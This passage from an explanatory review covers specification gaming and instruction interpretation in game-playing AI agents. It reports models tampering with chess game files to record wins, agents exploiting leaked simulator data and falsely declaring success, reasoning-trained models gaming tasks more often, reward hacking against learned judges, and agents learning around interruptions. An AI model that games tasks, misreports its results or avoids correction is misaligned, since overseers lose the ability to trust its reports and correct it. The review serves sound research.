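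### Winning at chess without outplaying the engine

The best-known case of a language model gaming an instruction in a game comes from chess. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told several models to win against a chess engine that was far too strong for any of them. The models made their moves through a computer's command line, which also gave them access to the files that ran the game.

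OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37% of its attempts, and won that way in about 6%. DeepSeek R1 also tried without encouragement, though less often. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers told them normal play would not work.

An agent can get a recorded win by tampering with the game, but hardly anyone who asks for a win at chess means that. These models were trained on a great deal of writing about chess and could have explained why tampering was cheating, so not knowing what the researchers wanted does not explain their behavior. They cheated partly because the researchers asked for a win that the models could not achieve by fair play.

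Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe the chess experiment as a single toy setting, which was one reason they built eight settings of their own. Their results also suggest that training models to reason contributes to the problem. They compared four pairs of openly available models, each made up of an earlier version and a later one trained further in reasoning, mainly by reinforcement learning. In every pair, the later version gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on programming tasks and 43% on the others. This kind of training often uses programming tasks, so the models may have learned some of this behavior there.

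Giving the models an acceptable way to fail reduced gaming in some settings. In the task with the empty article file, the researchers told the models to skip anything they could not solve, and the rate of gaming fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. This worked less well in the programming tasks. Still, the results suggest that some gaming happens because an instruction requires success and offers no alternative, as was largely the case for the chess models.

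Newer models have also taken shortcuts in games. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to design drones that would survive missions in bad weather and under enemy fire. The models could test up to 200 drones before submitting a final design and a report explaining it. The researchers wanted them to discover by experiment what was really destroying the drones. Some agents instead examined the simulator's software and found leaked information that identified the hidden scenario. This raised the drones' survival rate by an average of 18.5 percentage points in the affected trials. The researchers then fixed the leak.

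In 39 sessions, agents also declared success even though their drones' measured survival was well below the winning threshold. Agents could produce good designs without understanding the problem. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in their reports, so most winning designs probably came from trial and error. The drone experiment did not repeat the chess study, so comparing them cannot show whether newer models cheat more or less often.

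### Gaming, incompetence and improvisation

Gaming an instruction is different from failing at it through incompetence, and from improvising, which means finding a method the speaker did not expect but is happy with. The stacks of dirt in the dragon fight were an improvisation, because nobody had suggested them and it is hard to imagine the researchers objecting.

Whether a behaviour counts as gaming an instruction depends on what the person wanted. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) tests language models at finishing games as fast as possible. People who do this as a hobby prize glitches, and the paper mentions one in Super Mario Bros. that a player discovered 40 years after the game's release. An agent that found such a glitch would please a speedrunner but disappoint someone who wanted to watch it play through the levels.

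*Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) reports that the models Astra and Argon, used to look for faults in games, each found 31 of the 48 defects that the researchers had planted. Astra also found 11 unintentional ones. Agents with this ability will notice loopholes in other games too. What they do with a loophole depends on how well they understand what the person wants and whether they act on that understanding.

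Results that look like gaming may be incompetence. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* includes a boat race in a small grid, where the goal is to complete laps and the boat earns points for crossing arrows. The models are shown the grid and their possible moves, but not the goal. GPT-5-mini went back and forth over a single arrow, much like the boat in CoastRunners, but it averaged only 9.43 points out of about 50, a low score for an exploit. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count behaviour as gaming only if it is unintended and also scores highly. By that standard, GPT-5-mini's result suggests confusion at least as much as gaming.

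Incompetence can also look like good behaviour. In another grid from the same suite, an agent can be interrupted on its way to the goal, and the hidden score rewards it for not resisting. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a nearly perfect hidden score, but the researchers read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect. It walked straight onto the square, the game shut it down, and it concluded that it must have picked the object up.

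An agent that games a task is often unable to do it properly. The chess models, for example, tampered with a game they could not win. An agent that games a task it could have done properly is a different problem. A tester can distinguish the two by closing the loophole and running the task again. A capable agent will then do what the speaker meant, while one that needed the loophole will fail.

Researchers can't yet find out directly what an agent is trying to do, so they have to judge by what it does, preferably in more than one situation. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to first build an agent that tries to do what a person wants, and then make it good at doing so. But they point out that no one has a mathematical definition of "trying" for such a system, and that asking the agent is not enough because its answer may be unreliable.

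### Does language remove misspecification or only move it?

One view is that giving goals in words only moves the gap between goal and wish from the reward to the sentence and its interpretation. A finite sentence cannot rule out every unwanted way of satisfying it, and a stronger agent is more likely to find one, as with the lagoon in CoastRunners.

Suppose that the speaker would reject 1% of the ways to carry out an instruction. If an agent considers n of them at random, the chance that at least one is unacceptable is

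1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This is about 10% for 10 ways, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. The agent still has to choose one of the bad ways, which it is likely to do only if that way is easier or earns more reward. But a longer task and a more capable agent both raise n.

A case from the dungeon game NetHack shows how wider search can expose a flaw in the program that checks a task. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent whose task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It was trained with rewards based on a language model's judgments of what looks like progress. The agent was recorded as succeeding an unprecedented 40% of the time, but it did so without leaving the first level. It had learned to eat a monster that causes hallucinations, which made other monsters appear to change shape at random. When one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the program recorded a success.

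Earlier agents had not found this trick. The researchers suspect that the language model's guidance helped theirs explore more widely and discover rarer parts of the game. The flaw was in an ordinary success check written by people, so the agent was not twisting an instruction. Still, the result suggests that knowledge taken from language can help an agent find flaws without making it avoid them.

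Another argument is that the part of the agent that interprets the words is also only an approximation. It learned from data what people tend to mean, and the agent can learn to exploit its mistakes in training, just as it can exploit those of a model judge. Kenton and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model learned to write summaries that scored well with a reward model trained on human ratings. The scores kept rising, but eventually people rated the summaries poorly. Kenton and colleagues also mention agents that learned to negotiate by practising against each other. These agents were rewarded only for the outcome, not for using language people could understand, and they ended up with a language that made no sense to humans.

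These examples are strong evidence that training can lead an agent to exploit a learned judge's errors, a danger that is greatest during reinforcement learning. They are weaker evidence about an agent that is only following an instruction, because that agent isn't being trained against its own interpretation at the time.

The main counterargument is that pretraining already gives a model a lot of information about what people usually mean. The network that drove the boat in CoastRunners had no prior information about races. In the grid version, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without being told to, apparently because it recognised the track as a circuit. It scored 48.42 on the hidden measure of progress, about as high as possible.

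The same experiment is one of the few direct tests of how much stating the goal helps. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored −9.06 when it had to work out the goal and 21.96 when the researchers told it to complete laps. The instruction helped a great deal, but the paper concludes that making the task explicit does not by itself remove the failure. However, the model's visible score was also low, at 6.82, so it was not giving up laps to earn more points. It may have understood the instruction but steered badly.

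Knowledge from human play can help in a similar way. OpenAI trained VPT, the Minecraft model on which STEVE-1 was built, to obtain particular items. It learned a trick that made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted. The item was useless, but the model was still rewarded for it. Dharna and colleagues report that this did not happen with a version trained on the first few minutes of people's games, when players constantly craft basic tools. The researchers suspect that the habits it learned from those games were strong enough to keep it from picking up the trick.

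The chess study shows the limit of this argument, since a model can know what a person means and still do something else. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* shows how training can make this worse. When the researchers trained small models directly on the visible reward, that reward rose, but the hidden one did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were competent enough at the start to quickly find a routine that raised the visible reward, and they stopped exploring before they found the intended one. Larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, did no better in this respect.

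On this evidence, giving goals in language removes much of the misspecification that came from agents knowing nothing about human purposes, which was a large part of the trouble with scores. Misspecification remains when training rewards an agent for something other than what the speaker wants. SIMA learned by copying people, so it is less exposed to gaming than an agent trained with many success checks, although imitation has other faults.

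Defenders of language can also point out that most instructions are narrow and short-lived. "Open the map" gives an agent very little room to find an unintended solution, and the next instruction soon replaces it. This is a good reason not to worry much about gaming in SIMA's tests, but it will apply to fewer agents as tasks get longer. Even a single short instruction can lead an agent to take apart a wall, and the AM-BENCH results on missing constraints came from ordinary office tasks, not day-long projects.

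A person can correct an instruction by giving a new one, without retraining the agent. This is probably the biggest practical advantage of stating goals in words, but it depends on someone noticing the problem in time. Kenton and colleagues warn that a more capable agent may find and use a loophole faster, which leaves people less time to step in. The Minecraft researchers watched a live display and could stop the run at any moment. They never needed to, so the run did not test whether they would have caught a problem.

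Corrections can also affect what an agent learns if it is still in training. Kenton and colleagues describe a theoretical result about two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent trained with Q-learning learns to behave as if nobody will interrupt it, while one trained with SARSA learns to take interruptions into account. If a player stopped a SARSA agent whenever they saw it near the house, it might learn to leave the house alone, or to go there when the player is away.

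## Can questions, context or reasoning about the speaker recover what was meant?

If an agent told to "collect wood" takes apart a wall of the player's house, a correction comes too late to save the wall. It would be better if the agent knew beforehand that the player wanted to keep it. The agent could ask the player or work out what people usually mean by "collect wood". The player could also give it more context than one short sentence.

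### Asking before building

The SIMA Team write that SIMA 2 can ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. They don't report how often it asks, or how often it fails to ask when it should.

More data come from IGLU, a competition held in 2021 and 2022, in which an "architect" gives written instructions and a "builder" places coloured blocks in a small world like Minecraft's. To collect examples, the organisers had one person build something for a minute and then describe what they had done (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, *IDAT*, 2024). A second person tried to repeat it from the description or, if the description was unclear, wrote a question.

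The second person found 1,056 of the 8,136 instructions (13%) unclear. Most of the questions were about the colour of the blocks, the direction, the number of blocks, or which existing blocks to change. These are questions about reference, manner and the stopping point. None of the common questions was about what the builder had to leave alone, but a world of loose blocks contains little to damage.

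Three annotators judged whether each of the same 100 instructions needed a clarifying question, and their agreement was only "fair" on a standard scale. Because the people teaching an agent don't share a consistent rule for when to ask, the agent can't learn one from them.

Entrants in the competition trained models to decide whether an instruction needed a question. The top three averaged 0.76 on a measure that penalises both missed and needless questions, where 1 is perfect. The models also had to pick the right question from a pool that people had written. A model scored 1 for ranking the right question first, 1/2 for ranking it second, and so on, and the top three averaged 0.58. A real agent would have the harder task of writing the question itself. But current language models are much better at conversation than these models, which are several years old.

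Shi, Feng and Lipani (2022), in *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions*, measured separately how often a model failed to ask when it should have and how often it asked needlessly. They used 509 conversations between pairs of people building in Minecraft to train and test the model, which decided at each point whether to build, ask a question or say something else. In the 163 test cases where the human builder had asked a question, the model asked one 63.8% of the time and built 22.1% of the time. In the 1,616 cases where the human had built, it asked a question 4.3% of the time.

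Because building is so much more common than asking, a 4.3% rate of needless questions comes to about 70 of them, compared with 104 well-timed ones. When the model also had to learn where to place the blocks, the rate doubled to 8.6%. It then asked about 140 needless questions and only 99 well-timed ones, which most players would soon find tiresome.

How often an agent should ask depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and c the cost of a question. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

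pL > c.

Suppose a question takes five seconds of the player's time. If the agent might bring the wrong kind of wood, and sending it back would take 20 seconds, it should ask only if the chance of a mistake is above 25%. If it might take apart a wall that needs five minutes to rebuild, it should ask even if the chance of a mistake is only 2%. An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below one fixed level will therefore ask too often about minor mistakes or too rarely about serious ones.

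Sometimes it is easiest to act first and ask afterward. In the conversations that Shi and colleagues studied, 24% of the builders' messages asked for information, and another 21% checked something they had already done, as in "Is this the cross you wanted?" Checking afterward works well with blocks because a builder can remove them in a second.

### Carrying on without a goal

An agent can decide whether a question is worth asking only if it recognizes that it may be wrong. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) calls recognizing this a prerequisite for clarification and argues that earlier research concentrated on how agents word their questions.

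In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models stop to ask when they don't know their task. They used three text-only environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple experiments) and WebShop (online shopping). They took situations from the middle of a task, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and told the models that they could either act or ask a question.

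GPT-5.6 Sol acted without asking 81.3% of the time in the household, 36.7% in the science environment and 94.6% in the shop. Its behaviour depended heavily on whether the situation suggested a next step. For example, if it had just picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, the obvious next step was to open the safe. In household situations like this, it acted without asking 99.7% of the time, but only 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose an object or a place. This resembles a visual shortcut, except that the text suggests the action.

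Some models recognised that the task was missing but acted anyway. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions in the shop without a task, and for 920 of them it acknowledged that it lacked the user's requirements.

No real user would ask for "xxxx", so Liu and colleagues also ran whole tasks with more realistic faults. They shortened "put a kettle in the shelf" to "kettle shelf". In some of the science tasks, they removed the rule about which box to choose at the end of the experiment. In the shop, they asked for two conflicting sizes. Five models each attempted 150 episodes per environment in each of three conditions, for a total of 6,750 episodes. The agent received the full description, the faulty description with a chance to ask questions, or the faulty description with no chance to ask. If it asked about the missing requirement, it was given the full description.

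The agent asked no questions in 82.2% of the episodes where the description was faulty and it had a chance to ask. This figure overstates the problem, because some of the faults hardly needed a question. GPT-5.6 Sol never asked what "kettle shelf" and similar phrases meant, yet it completed 90.0% of the household tasks, compared with 94.7% when it had the full descriptions.

The science tasks are a better test, because the agent often had no way to guess the missing rule. The figures are percentages of episodes:

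| Model | Success, full description | Success, faulty, could ask | Success, faulty, could not ask | Could ask but never did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.0 | 52.0 | 35.3 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.3 | 58.7 | 48.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 76.0 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.7 | 18.7 | 20.7 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.7 | 18.0 | 19.3 | 45.3 |

Asking questions helped GPT-5.6 Sol a good deal. It asked in only about a fifth of the episodes, but its success rate was almost 17 points higher than when it couldn't ask. In 62 cases, it succeeded with the full description but failed with the faulty one even though it could ask questions. It asked none in 59 of those cases. In some of them, it completed the experiment and then chose a box without finding out which one the user wanted.

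Qwen3-8B asked questions more often than any other model, but its questions were poor. It asked something in more than half of the science episodes but received the full description in only 12.7%. Asking where an object was or how to carry out a step did not get it the full description, because the description would not have answered those questions.

Liu and colleagues suspect that training on recorded examples is part of the cause. They trained seven open models on such examples, always with a complete task description. During training, the models gave less weight to the description and more to the current situation. The researchers then changed the task so that the recorded action was wrong, for instance by asking for red when the recorded agent had chosen blue. Llama-3.1-8B repeated the recorded action in 2.6% of its responses to household tasks before training and in 42.9% after.

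Teaching a model to restate its task before acting did not solve this. In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, but then it put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

The researchers' own remedy measures how well the model predicts a recorded response under the right task and under a similar but wrong one. If L is the prediction loss, they calculate the ratio

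ρ = L(wrong task) / L(right task).

A high ratio, ρ, means the task affects the prediction. If ρ falls below its value at the start of training, ρ₀, the method adds a penalty proportional to log ρ₀ − log ρ. This raised Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%. The method makes an agent rely more on the words it receives, which is a different skill from noticing that something is missing from them.

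Robotics researchers are trying to build robots that ask clarifying questions. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) proposes robots that resolve ambiguous instructions through several turns of dialogue. *CLARA* (2026) uses targeted questions to turn a request such as "clean this room" into a specific description of the intended result. Such questions can settle which objects the speaker means, how to do the task and when to stop. They are much less likely to uncover a rule the agent has no reason to suspect, as the AM-BENCH estimates by Huang and colleagues suggested.

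### Treating the request as evidence

An agent can also infer some of what the speaker left unsaid by treating the request as evidence about the goal rather than as the whole goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea for rewards.

In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't mention lava because there is none where she expects the robot to go. If the robot later comes across lava and takes the reward literally, it may drive in. But a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour in the places Alice had in mind, so her failure to mention lava isn't evidence of whether she would mind the robot driving into it.

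Let R̃ be the reward Alice wrote, R* the one she really wants, and M the world she had in mind. The robot calculates

P(R*|R̃,M) ∝ P(R̃|R*,M) · P(R*).

P(R*) is how plausible the true reward was to begin with. P(R̃|R*,M) is high if following the written reward in M would have produced good results under the true reward. The number β represents how skilled the robot assumes Alice is at designing rewards. The robot then chooses a plan with acceptable results even under the worst of the plausible rewards.

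In small grid worlds, a robot that reasoned this way largely avoided the lava, while one that took the reward literally often drove into it. The first robot also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, because it went to the target that both recognised. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case with the boat race, where points and winning may go together when someone designs the reward but not later. An agent that considered both goals would look for a route that served both, rather than circling in a lagoon, which only earns points.

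The method has serious limits. A robot that avoids everything its designer failed to mention will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. It can't discover a goal that isn't on its list of possible rewards. The method also assumes that designers make simple, random errors, but people may repeat the same mistake. The robot also has to work out how it would have behaved under many different rewards, which is feasible in a small grid but takes a great deal of computation in a game like Valheim.

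Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that people interpret language in much the same way. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all". For an instruction g, a screen o and a possible wish w, the calculation is

P(w|o,g) = P(g|w,o) P(w|o) / Σ_w′ P(g|w′,o) P(w′|o).

P(w|o), the prior, is the probability of the wish before the player speaks. P(g|w,o) is the probability that a player with that wish would use those words. The sum in the denominator makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

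Suppose a player in Valheim says "get wood". The agent's prior is 0.9 that the player wants wood from trees and 0.1 that any wood will do, including wood from the house. A player who wants wood from trees says "get wood" without adding detail 60% of the time. A player who would accept wood from the house does so only 20% of the time, because they would usually mention such an unusual permission.

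| What the player means | Prior | Probability of saying just "get wood" | Prior × probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From trees | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| From anywhere, including my house | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The agent becomes more confident that the house is off limits, although the player never mentioned it. Most of that confidence was already in the prior, which an agent might learn from recordings of play or from text. The agent may not need to settle the question, because wood from a tree would please the player in either case. If there is a tree nearby, the agent can chop that.

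This kind of reasoning is therefore good at supplying constraints that most people share, but much less useful for working out when the agent should stop. If 60% of players want a few logs and 40% want enough for a hut, and both groups say "collect wood" equally often, the phrase gives the agent no evidence about which amount a player wants. The agent would have to look at what the player was doing earlier, or ask.

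### Learning a person's preferences from their requests

In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) tested the idea with real speakers, though not in a video game. One person received a set of preferences about airlines, prices and other flight features, which was hidden from their partner. In each round, this person saw three flights and told the partner in their own words which one to book. The partner earned more by learning the preferences well enough to book later flights without help.

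If the speaker asks for "the JetBlue flight", and it happens to be the most expensive of the three, the airline probably matters more to them than the price. A model that looked only at which flight they chose might conclude that they like expensive flights. Lin and colleagues therefore assume that a speaker is partly trying to get the right flight now and partly describing what they like in general:

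P(g|w,o) = α P_action(g|w,o) + (1 − α) P_reward(g|w).

P_action is the probability of the words if the speaker only wants to identify the right choice, and P_reward is their probability as a description of the speaker's preferences. The balance between the two depends on α, which the researchers set to 0.5.

The model was tested on new sets of three flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time. It chose the speaker's favourite 59.1% of the time. A version that used only the flight the speaker had asked for scored 52.8%, and one that used only the words as a description scored 57.8%. Using both was therefore 1.3 percentage points better than using the description alone.

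The model would have reached 62.9% if it had been told in each round which of the two versions to rely on, but in practice that is hard to determine. As Lin and colleagues note, someone who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue in general or may only be pointing out one flight. Similarly, a Valheim player who says "get the wood by the river" may be saving the trees near the house or may just have seen some wood by the river. An agent that wrongly assumes the player is saving the trees could walk to the river for wood every evening.

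The later paper *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) used a language model to turn descriptions from the same flight game into a structured list of features. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) relates the same distinction between instructions and descriptions to an agent's autonomy. A player who directs an agent every ten seconds can manage with instructions alone. If the agent will work alone for an hour, "I like the house as it is" may be more useful than directions to a particular tree, because it applies to situations the player hasn't foreseen.

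### When the agent misjudges the speaker

The calculation for "get wood" is only as good as the agent's idea of how people talk. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that players always spell out their restrictions. It thinks that someone who wanted to protect the house would say just "get wood" only 5% of the time, and that someone who didn't care would say it 90% of the time. With the same prior as before, the probability that the player wants wood only from trees is now

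(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.33.

The agent received the same words and started with the same prior, but it now concludes that the house is probably a permitted target. The arithmetic is correct, and the player did nothing unusual.

An agent can also count the same evidence more than once. If the player says "get wood" on three evenings and the agent treats each request as separate evidence, the original calculation gives a 99.6% probability that the player wants wood only from trees. But the player may say "get wood" out of habit, in which case the second and third requests add almost no evidence. Lin and colleagues' model treats requests as independent, even though the researchers noticed that speakers kept mentioning the same few features.

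Liu and colleagues recorded another way an agent can misread evidence in their online shop. Given "xxxx" as its task, Qwen3.5-Plus saw that it had already selected grey on a page selling curtains. It reasoned that the user must have wanted grey ("otherwise why click it?") and bought the curtains. The guess may well have been right, since the selection came from a recording made with the real task. But an agent that reasons this way will also treat its own earlier mistakes as the user's wishes.

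### Drawings, corrections and standing rules

Some instructions are easier to draw than to put into words. The SIMA Team found that they could draw on the current image of the game to show SIMA 2 a place, a path or an object. A circle around a tree shows which tree the player means, and a line can show the way to it. The team also gave SIMA 2 and Gemini Pro a diagram of a campfire that included the materials and steps for building it.

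A picture can therefore show what an instruction refers to and some of how to carry it out. It doesn't show which of its details matter, as the STEVE-1 researchers found when their clip of a log tower led the agent to gather logs. It also won't protect the house unless the player thinks to cross the house out on it.

Corrections during play can deal with problems as they appear. They work particularly well for how the agent does a task and when it stops, because the player can see it starting the wrong way or tell it that it has enough. People rely on corrections heavily when they work with each other. In the Minecraft conversations that Shi and colleagues used, one person directed another, and the average structure had 23.5 blocks. The builder made an average of 49.5 block movements, some of which may have been for temporary supports, and the architect sent 22.5 messages, almost one per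 block.

An agent also has to be able to act on a correction. In 45 comparisons for IGLU, human evaluators played live games with two building agents at a time and chose the better one. They tended to give very specific instructions when correcting an agent, but none of the agents completed the tasks or met their expectations. They often complained that the agents responded poorly to commands and placed blocks imprecisely. Mohanty and colleagues add that the automatic score, which compares the finished structure with the target, did not reliably show what had gone wrong. *Improving Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (2023) uses another version of the task, in which a simulated architect helps the builder after mistakes, but the builder gets a text description of the world and so doesn't have to recognise anything by sight.

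Very few recent studies seem to test any of these remedies in 3D games. *MineCEraft* (2026) gives language models deliberately underspecified building instructions in Minecraft, but it focuses mainly on construction rather than dialogue with the person who wants the building. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often an agent in a 3D game asks when it should, or how much damage its questions prevent. Liu and colleagues' three conditions would transfer easily to a game, as long as the testers also counted needless questions and checked the state of the player's house afterwards.

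Stating a constraint is still the most reliable way to get an agent to respect it, since the agents in AM-BENCH rarely broke a rule when they had full instructions. The agent must also remember the rule, and SIMA 2 tends to lose track of earlier instructions. The software around the agent could add "leave the house and the chests alone" to every request, so that the player has to say it only once. An agent that followed this rule exactly could still fell a tree onto the roof if neither it nor the player had thought about which way the tree would fall.
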